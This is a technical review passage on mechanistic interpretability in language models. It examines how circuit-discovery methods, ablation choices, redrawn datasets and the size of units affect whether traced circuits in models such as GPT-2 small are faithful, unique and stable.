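Corrupting one input at a time reveals both connections in the AND gate, because the gate needs both inputs. It reveals neither connection in the OR gate, because the other input is enough to activate the gate. Restoring one input at a time reveals both OR connections but neither AND connection, because one restored input can't activate an AND gate alone. Both methods reveal the connections in the ADDER gate.

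Most automated searches corrupt a clean run. Edge Pruning, like ACDC, usually keeps only one edge of an OR gate, and the starting values of its mask determine which edge it keeps. Edge attribution patching (EAP) tends to miss every OR edge, as expected given its difficulty with flat gradients.

Chen and colleagues modified all three methods to search in both directions. They classified an edge as AND if only corruption found it, as OR if only restoration found it, and as ADDER if both did. They tested the classification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same receiver. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

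The researchers compared circuits of equal size, with between 100 and 5,000 edges, on three tasks. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing one found by corruption alone, so the combined search had left fewer useful routes behind. The difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by corruption alone, whereas circuits found only by restoration were less faithful. Corrupting a clean run is therefore a reasonable way to find a small circuit that reproduces the answer, but it tends to miss other routes that can produce it.

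In the indirect object identification task, OR gates almost always received edges from components with the same function, which fits the idea that OR gates connect backup routes. AND gates usually received edges from components with different functions. The labels are less certain for individual edges. If the corruption search keeps more edges than the restoration search, some ADDER edges will appear only in the corruption circuit, and the method will misclassify them as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore gave both circuits about the same number of edges and found that this kept such errors low. Their three gate types also leave out receivers that respond only when their inputs differ.

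### Controls for each error

Each of these errors has a control that researchers can run on the same network.

| Possible error | Control | Result that suggests the error |
|---|---|---|
| A patch opened a dormant pathway | Copy the whole component, then patch without the part that later layers can't read | The effect vanishes or shrinks sharply |
| Training inflated a learned effect | Copy the whole state at the same place | The learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state |
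| An ablated activation was outside its normal range | Replace it with values from several real inputs | The damage disappears |
| Later components hid the effect of an ablation | Hold them at their original values during the ablation | The effect grows |
| Corruption missed an OR connection | Restore the component in a corrupted run, or ablate both routes together | The component has an effect after all |
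| Restoration missed an AND connection | Corrupt the component in a clean run | The component has an effect after all |

For learned directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state alongside the effect of the direction, each with a margin of error. They also repeat the patch with attention frozen. The full check takes at most five patched runs for each pair of prompts. In the movie review, the check supported some of the original results. At the word "sweet" in layer 8, the DAS direction moved the answer 53% as far as replacing the review did, and copying the whole state moved it 54% as far.

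Searching in both directions also takes much less compute than testing combinations of components. Ablating every pair of the 26 heads in the indirect object identification circuit would take 325 experiments, and ablating every possible subset would take about 67 million.

The controls also have weaknesses. Copying a whole component can show no effect even when routes inside it matter, because two real routes can cancel. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and they doubt that it could occur in every MLP layer between two communicating heads. Holding later components at their original values can also put the network into a mixed state that no input would produce. If an effect appears only when those components are held, researchers need to check whether the values of the held and ablated components, taken together, are within the normal range.

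## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

Several subgraphs of the same network may reproduce its outputs well enough to count as circuits for a behaviour, although researchers usually speak of "the" circuit. In a very small network, researchers can check every candidate and count how many qualify.

### Counting every circuit in a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks trained on logic functions contain more than one circuit for the same behaviour. Its main example is a network that computes XOR from two inputs, with two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The researchers listed every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output and ran each one alone, with all other neurons and connections removed. Of these subgraphs, 85 gave the right answer every time.

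They then tried to interpret each of the 85 circuits as an arrangement of logic gates. Starting from the inputs, they looked for gates such as AND and OR that matched each neuron, dividing its activations into one range for "true" and another for "false". On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit, about 45,500 in total.

An even smaller network, with two hidden neurons, shows how one circuit can have two interpretations:

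$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a+2b-1), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

| True inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

We can read $h_1$ as an OR gate that is true at 1 and 2, and $h_2$ as an AND gate that is true only at 3. It fits equally well to read $h_1$ as an AND gate that is true only at 2, and $h_2$ as an OR gate that is true at 1 and 3. In both readings, the output is true when the OR gate is true and the AND gate is false.

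An interchange intervention can distinguish these interpretations. Suppose one input is true and a researcher replaces $h_1$ with 0, its value when neither input is true. The output falls from 1 to $3 \times 0 - 2 \times 1 = -2$, which counts as false. The output should become false if $h_1$ is the OR gate. If $h_1$ were the AND gate, it would have been false both before and after the swap, so the output should have stayed true.

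Even this stricter test left Méloux and colleagues with many explanations. They listed 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could compute and tested two on their main example. Both formulas matched the network on every swap, and there were 159 ways to assign their gates to neurons.

The counts grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of gate assignments that passed the swap test rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers considered only subgraphs that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the counts, up to about four functions. Networks that perform more tasks may therefore have fewer possible interpretations,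 which is relevant to language models because they perform many tasks.

The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't list all its subgraphs, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these works with the earlier layers left intact, so the whole network has at least as many.

These totals include circuits that differ by a single harmless connection, so they don't mean that a network computes XOR in 85 separate ways. Many overlapping subgraphs can also each be sufficient, just as many different groups of shareholders can each add up to a majority. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

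If researchers only want to predict and control a network, any circuit that lets them do so may be good enough, even if it isn't the only one. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

### Subgraphs of GPT-2 that hardly overlap

GPT-2 small has far too many subgraphs to list. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search for alternatives that starts with DiscoGP, which learns a mask over the edges and sets everything outside the subgraph to zero. Once DiscoGP has found a subgraph $R$, the researchers run it again with an extra penalty:

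$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}}(R) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the total number of edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the new search favours keeping edge $e$. The penalty rises the more the new search favours edges from the old subgraph, which pushes training towards other edges that can do the same task.

For indirect object identification, this produced two subgraphs that both chose the right name every time:

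| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subgraphs share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other test sets, covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of subgraphs had accuracies of 91% to 100% and shared 5% to 11% of their edges.

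The set of edges shared by all the subgraphs shrank as the researchers added more subgraphs. After 20 searches on the name task, only 11 of the 7,382 edges found in at least one subgraph appeared in every one. Results on Pythia-160M, another small model, followed the same pattern, although its subgraphs for the name task averaged only about 80% accuracy.

A and B differ more in their connections than in their nodes. Each uses about 70% of GPT-2's nodes, and 64% of the nodes found in either are in both. They would look much more alike in a diagram that showed heads and layers without the connections between them.

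Accuracy is a fairly low standard here. A subgraph is correct if it scores the right name above the wrong one, which random guessing would achieve half the time. It doesn't have to reproduce the model's logit difference or its predictions for any other word, so two subgraphs can both score 100% while giving quite different outputs.

### A pathway with three edges

The researchers next looked for a small core within the 11 shared edges and found a chain of three. With everything else set to zero, the model chose the right name 86.7% of the time. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

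Head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The three-edge chain probably succeeds by using the head differently from the full model. It supplies the head with values but no queries or keys, so the head can't favour one position over another and spreads its attention evenly. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the head would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. This can identify the name that occurs only once.

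*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also reports the effect of removing these edges from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two, or all three, reduces it to about 31%. Because the edges form a chain, removing one already breaks the whole route, so the model doesn't need this route to stay accurate. The much larger drop after a second removal must come from damage to other routes that use the same edges. For example, the edge into the first MLP layer supplies information to almost every later component.

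The paper concludes that none of the three edges is indispensable. But when the researchers banned all three from the search, DiscoGP could no longer find a subgraph with accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only after they divided the task by word order and searched each half separately. Dividing the task makes it easier, because if the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, as it is in one of the halves, a subgraph can copy that name without detecting that the other one occurs twice. The successful searches therefore don't show that GPT-2 has another way to do the full task without these edges.

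### Why there could be so many

The researchers propose the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis to explain their results. It holds that a model's computation is spread over many edges whose contributions add up, and that so many combinations of edges are possible that some very different ones must give nearly the same total.

Suppose there are 20 edges, each of which adds a whole number from 0 to 100 to a score. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them but only 1,001 possible totals, so many choices must share a total. The paper's proof applies the same argument to a transformer. If each edge contributes at most $B$ to any output score and totals within $\delta$ of each other count as equal, then subgraphs of $s$ edges can produce at most

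$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

distinguishable results, where $D$ is the number of scores to match over all prompts. If there are more subgraphs than $K$, at least two of them must match. With enough extra subgraphs, two of those that match will also have few edges in common.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of scores grows. In the example, two prompts give $1{,}001^2$, or about a million, possible pairs of totals, which is more than the number of choices, so a match is no longer certain. The argument also shows only that two subgraphs match each other, not that either matches the full model. The theorem extends the match to the full model by assuming that pruning changes the output too little to affect the answer. It also assumes that the contributions of edges simply add up, which may be a poor approximation when a search removes 96%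 of the edges. The hypothesis makes alternative circuits plausible, but it can't show that GPT-2 uses them.

### Ablations whose errors cancel

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* goes further, claiming that the alternative subgraphs are already active when the model runs normally. If so, they would differ from the backup heads that take over after an ablation. But the subgraphs came from a search for edges that give the right answer when nearly everything else is set to zero. Setting so much to zero introduces errors, and this kind of search can select subgraphs in which some of those errors cancel out.

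A hypothetical model chooses between "Mary" and "John", with a positive score meaning "Mary". Component P determines the choice by adding 4 when Mary is right and −4 when John is right. Component K always adds −1, and component L always adds 1. A neuron N computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + u)$, where $x$ is 1 when Mary is right and −1 when John is right. Component U always sets $u$ to −3, so N never activates in the full model.

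| | Mary is right | John is right |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | −4 |
| N | 0 | 0 |
| K | −1 | −1 |
| L | 1 | 1 |
| Full model | 4 | −4 |
| N and K alone, with everything else set to zero | 1 | −1 |

With U set to zero, N adds 2 when Mary is right and nothing when John is right. Cutting U therefore pushes the score towards Mary by 1 on average, and cutting L pushes it towards John by 1. These errors cancel, so the score has the right sign on both prompts. A search could report two circuits with perfect accuracy and no common parts, P alone and N with K, even though N does nothing in the full model.

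A stricter test would keep the supposed circuit and cut a random selection of everything else. If P and L are cut but U is left in place, N and K give −1 on both prompts, which is wrong for the prompt whose correct answer is Mary. P gives the right answer whichever of the other components are cut. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses random ablation for a similar reason.

Some of the paper's controls are relevant to this problem. The researchers deleted each subgraph from the full model and measured how well the rest performed. This test would expose the false circuit in the example, because the model still answers both prompts correctly without N and K. Deleting either A or B reduced GPT-2's performance to about 46%, so both subgraphs passed.

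DiscoGP trains its subgraphs so that the rest of the model performs at chance. The search therefore partly selects for passing this test, which makes the result less reassuring. All 20 subgraphs in the larger experiment also contain the three edges in the chain, and removing those edges alone reduces the full model to 31%. Deleting any of the 20 was therefore likely to do serious damage, whatever its other edges do.

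The same control is also evidence against A and B working independently. Deleting A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and about 30,000 others in place, yet the model still can't do the task. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are essential to both. If they aren't, having almost all the other edges on must stop B from working, since B works when almost all of them are off.

Another control repeated the search several times without the overlap penalty, so that the runs differed only in their random starting values. Pairs of subgraphs for the name task then shared 18.5% of their edges. The penalty therefore exaggerates the differences but doesn't create all of them. This control can't rule out cancelling errors, since it still sets the other edges to zero.

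The most useful comparison is with other search methods that replace the missing signals with values from another input. These values are more realistic than zeros, so they are less likely to activate a neuron like N.

| Method | Value on cut edges | What the search tries to match | Edges in every run | Edges in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Zero | All predictions | 302 | 6,951 |
| ACDC | From another input | All predictions | 174 | 608 |
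| Edge Pruning | From another input | All predictions | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning | From another input | The right answer | 35 | 644 |

With realistic values and a search that tries to match all the predictions, both methods found the same edges in every run for about 29% of the total. Using zeros reduced this to 4% for ACDC, and scoring only the answer reduced it to 5% for Edge Pruning. Much of the variety therefore depends on the ablation and on how little the subgraph has to reproduce. Some of it survives even in the most favourable rows, so GPT-2 doesn't have one subgraph that every search recovers. (Changes to the prompts can also alter the result.)

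There is good evidence that many subgraphs of GPT-2 can produce the right name when a search isolates them, but much weaker evidence that the model normally uses many separate mechanisms to do so. A more direct test would be to run the full model, replace only the values on B's edges with those from a corrupted prompt, and see whether the answer changes.

### The Lion King neurons

The same question arises for groups of neurons. In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay for Goodfire, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. Researchers used an attribution graph to identify a group of 18 neurons related to the film. When they removed the group, the model answered "Simba", the hero. The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, and 0.91 after they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

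The random control doesn't show whether all 18 are necessary or whether a different group would have the same effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) investigated such questions with groups of 12 neurons, each of which has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all. This single-author November preprint covers only models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. It didn't test Goodfire's neurons because the 32-billion-parameter model was too large for the available hardware.

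The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B whose removal most affected the answer. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons also reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons look like a small circuit for recalling capitals.

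But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, compared with a usual size of about 2.5. Setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model needs to answer this type of question, not information about a particular capital. That also explains why the effect carried over so well to new questions. A comparison with random neurons couldn't reveal that the signal was constant, because most random neurons don't supply a constant that the model relies on.

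The second experiment used questions closer to the riddle, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and set them to their activations from the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", on most questions.

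| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer changed by the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answer changed by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer also changed by each of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smallest subset that changed the *Lion King* answer | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |

Changing the answer rarely required altering the whole group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, altering either of two completely separate parts of the group was enough. This could be because many neurons contribute to one signal and the answer changes once enough of them are altered, which is a simpler explanation than the model having two circuits for the question.

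Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for "Scar" by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2.5, any six neurons are enough to reverse it, so the group can be divided into two separate sets that each reverse it. If the preference starts at 4, each neuron still has the same effect, but nine are needed, and any two sets of nine share at least six neurons.

The results fit this account fairly well. The summed effects of single neurons, scaled down somewhat, predicted most of the variation between subsets. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the initial preference was below 4, and in 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

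These groups were more specific than those in the capitals experiment, with similar effects when the question was reworded and much weaker effects on other questions. But some of the change was simple disruption, since copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the preference for the right answer. Yavuz judged the separate subsets by the model's scores and didn't check what text it would write. Four small *Lion King* subsets that did make the model write "Simba" all shared the same two neurons.

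### Training a model to have fewer connections

If dense connections give each task so many alternative circuits, a network with fewer connections might have fewer circuits per task. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero, then pruned them to find the smallest circuit for each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely impaired its performance on the task.

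A smaller circuit is easier to read, but it may not be the only one that produces the behaviour. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by including more edges, so researchers still have to choose where a circuit ends, even with sparse training.

A later replication with small models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also exposed problems with the pruning. A circuit of about ten nodes was enough to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. The researcher then changed the targets to nonsense, requiring "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. Pruning still found a circuit, with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The original model had never learned to continue sentences this way, so the pruning had produced the behaviour.

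Some circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, it spread its attention evenly but still copied the right information, because the remaining value nodes responded strongly only to names. Head 10.7 probably plays a similar role in GPT-2's three-edge chain. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that detected questions in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

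Part of the problem comes from normalisation. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up whatever is left before the model computes its output. A weak signal that hardly affects the full model can therefore determine the output of a pruned one. Holding the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger.

The clearest evidence on whether a behaviour has only one circuit comes from sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The data used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first-named person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender.

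The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. But in 100 pruning runs, 77 of which met the required accuracy, many circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero. The same sparse model therefore contained circuits that agreed on the prompts used to find them but gave opposite answers on new ones. In this case, the choice of circuit matters even for predicting the model's behaviour.

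The replication set ablated activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which usually gave larger and possibly more faithful circuits. Holding the scaling fixed improved the results on same-gender sentences in one model and worsened them in another. These findings are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training.

Researchers can also study a sparse model without pruning it for a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of individual nonzero weights have an interpretable role, which isn't true of dense models. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so even a complete list of roles wouldn't determine where one circuit ends and another begins.

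## Does the traced circuit stay the same when the data or settings change?

Researchers can get a different result without looking for a rival circuit if they test the same circuit in another way, search with other examples, or divide the network into larger or smaller units. A different test score doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit is wrong, because the two tests may measure different things. A circuit that changes when a few examples change is more worrying, because the network has stayed the same.

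### Re-testing three published circuits

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how far a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the details of the ablation. They list six choices that every researcher has to make:

- the size of the nodes, such as layers, heads, neurons or features
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths from input to output
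- which value to substitute
- whether to treat all token positions alike
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Miller and colleagues then re-tested three circuits in small language models, starting with the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had reported that this circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Their circuit specifies edges, but they tested it by ablating whole nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the score rose substantially. In the test closest to the original claim, which ablated edges and used the token positions that the original circuit specified, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference in favour of the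 right name was larger than the full model's. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when nodes were ablated. Treating all token positions alike also lowered the score.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose a circuit has these logit differences on two prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
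| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100% or 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which gives 100% here. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives 137.5%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real IOI circuit.

The example also shows that the average can be perfect even when the match is poor on both prompts. For the IOI circuit, the middle half of the prompt scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it.

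The second circuit completes argument names in Python documentation, in a model with four attention layers and no MLP layers. It scored much better when Miller and colleagues replaced the edges outside it with averages than when they resampled them. Restricting the circuit to its published token positions also gave low scores, which suggests that its components matter at positions left out of the diagram.

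The third circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, in a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Its accuracy was much lower with resampling than with mean ablation, partly because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from another sport, so resampling adds evidence for a wrong answer. Mean-ablating the entire model reduced its accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing, while resampling the entire model reduced it to 0%. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling. The researchers who published it only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result doesn't refute them.

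### What the ablation asks of the circuit

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built by Tracr, a tool that converts a program into weights, so its mechanism is known in advance. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x".

One edge in this transformer carries each letter's position to an attention head. The positions are the same for every input, so resampling replaces the signal on that edge with an identical one, and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the signal, so the edge is needed under that test. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but used search methods based on resampling, so the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the search, and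 made every method search over edges, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

Both circuits are correct, but one includes the part that supplies position information, while the other starts with that information already present. A difference between two such circuits is not evidence against discrete pathways, as long as researchers state which task each circuit performs.

This defence doesn't cover everything that changed the scores. The order of dividing and averaging has nothing to do with the task. The score also rose steadily with the number of reference sentences used to calculate the averages, although collecting more sentences doesn't change the task GPT-2 performs. A faithfulness score of 87% therefore describes a circuit together with a testing procedure, and researchers can't compare it with a score from a different procedure.

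### Redrawing the examples

Changing the examples can change which edges a search selects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied this effect for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and related methods. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year.

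In GPT-2 small, an edge's effect, measured with exact patches, varied considerably from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the average effect. Gradient-based estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) varied even more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the average.

An average can be reliable even when the individual values vary. If an edge has an average effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 100 prompts will usually fall within 0.1 of the true value. An edge far above the cut-off will stay in the circuit, but one near the cut-off may enter or leave depending on which prompts are used. A circuit with many borderline edges can therefore look unstable even if its strongest edges never change.

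To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and ran the full search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Below, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them, and circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

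| Change to the examples | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the original prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.56 means that two circuits of 100 edges each have about 72 edges in common.

Surprisingly, redrawing the same prompts disturbed the circuits more than rewording them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, while individual edges fluctuate with the sample. A redrawn dataset also contains only about 63% of the original prompts on average, some of them several times, so each search uses fewer distinct prompts. The paraphrase figures are not fully comparable with the others, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the agreement task. Paraphrases produced the highest overlap of the three, although *Certified Circuits* cites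 this study as evidence that circuits change markedly under paraphrase.

Changing the settings on fixed data had a larger effect in some cases. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one EAP-IG search patched with averages and summed the scores across prompts, while another patched with corrupted activations and took the median score. The first found a circuit with 28 edges and the second found one with 10. The circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the first disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts and the second on 20%.

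On the other tasks, the same model's circuits mostly fail to reproduce its answers, so variation among them is weak evidence about whether the model has one mechanism or several. Its IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on 69–82% of prompts. Its agreement circuits did so on 73–76%.

The Llama circuits also varied more than those in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. They caution that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are valid, because better estimates or more data might reduce it.

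### Certifying a circuit against changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* uses similar resampling to choose the circuit. The method randomly deletes examples, runs any existing search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if more than a proportion $\tau$ of the runs selected it, and excludes it if more than $\tau$ of the runs left it out. Components that meet neither threshold are labelled undecided and also stay out of the circuit.

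The method comes with a guarantee, at 99.9% confidence, for up to $r$ edits to the dataset. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If each run deletes each example with probability $p$, then

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The main image experiments used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $r = 1$.

To see why, suppose someone replaces one example. In 60% of the runs, the random deletion removes that example anyway, so the replacement makes no difference. At worst, the result changes in all of the other 40%. A component that was selected in more than 95% of runs will therefore still be selected in more than 55%. Two replacements together could affect up to 64% of runs, enough to overturn the majority.

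This calculation guarantees only that the majority vote stays the same, whereas the theorem in *Certified Circuits* claims that the decision itself does. Suppose a search selects a component whenever at least one of six particular examples survives. It selects the component in $1 - 0.6^6 = 95.3\%$ of runs, so the method includes it. Removing one of the six examples lowers the figure to $1 - 0.6^5 = 92.2\%$, and the component becomes undecided. A single edit can therefore remove a component from the circuit, although it can't change a confident inclusion into a confident exclusion.

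The guarantee can cover more edits, up to 59 in the reported experiments. Covering 59 edits at the same threshold requires deleting each example with probability about 0.99, so the dataset must be large enough for a search to work on the roughly 1% that remains.

The guarantee also doesn't cover changes to the ablation, the search method or the cut-off. A search that returned the same arbitrary subgraph for any data would pass. Certification can remove components that depend on the sample, but researchers still need interventions to show that the remaining ones play the roles shown in the diagram.

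In GPT-2 small, the certified IOI circuit kept 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for an ordinary EAP-IG circuit, and both always chose the right name. In the image classifier ResNet-101, certified circuits identified 95% of ordinary test images, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full network. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%.

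A circuit that succeeds where the network fails is not a faithful copy of the network. Each image circuit is for one class and is tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles. For digital watches, certification kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped others that respond mostly to hands and wrists. The resulting circuit is more specific to watches, but it represents the network less accurately if the network normally uses wrists to recognise watches.

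### What averaging over token positions loses

Most automated searches score an edge by summing its effects over all token positions. Suppose an edge raises the logit difference by 2 at one name and lowers it by 2 at another. Its total is 0, so the search drops it, even though the network uses it at both names. Conversely, if an edge matters at only one position, the circuit keeps it at every position.

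*Position-Aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extends EAP to score edges separately at different positions. Since prompts vary in length, the method divides each one into spans by role, such as the subject of a sentence, and compares spans with the same role across prompts. The resulting circuits had a better balance between size and faithfulness than circuits that ignored position.

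Comparing lists of edges can mislead researchers about whether a circuit is stable. Two searches may return the same edges even though the network uses them at different positions in the sentence. They may also return different edges because a small change in the prompts altered how the effects at different positions cancelled out.

### Large units recur and small units don't

The size of the units has a more systematic effect. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

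Each of the 1,000 examples per task had its own circuit, made up of the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. Consistency was the share of each individual circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. For specificity, the study compared the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. It did all this with EAP-IG and again with relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient differently.

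| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost to a task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra accuracy lost to a task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers recur across examples, but ablating the circuit for one task, such as addition, damages other tasks about as much as ablating their own circuits does. Ablating a neuron circuit damages its own task far more than other tasks, but few of its neurons recur across examples. Mean ablation gave the same pattern as zero ablation.

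The overlap between tasks explains much of this. With EAP-IG, circuits made of larger units overlapped by 0.56 on average between two different tasks. In the Gemma 2 models, the overlap ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. Neuron circuits for different tasks never overlapped by more than 0.19, except for the two sets of science questions, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

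The small number of MLP layers in the Gemma base model helps explain its result. The model has 234 heads and MLP layers in total, so the top 10% is about 24 nodes, and 93.5% of the nodes in its circuits were MLP layers. Since the model has only 26 MLP layers, its circuit for any task includes most of them. Such a circuit would recur across examples whether or not the task had its own mechanism. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP layers and three were heads, one of which attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text.

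Finding the same component in two circuits is weak evidence that the tasks use the same algorithm, because the model may need that component for almost everything. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 Medium in which the circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads. The two tasks may well share a mechanism, but researchers would need to compare them with unrelated tasks to rule out heads that the model uses for almost any task.

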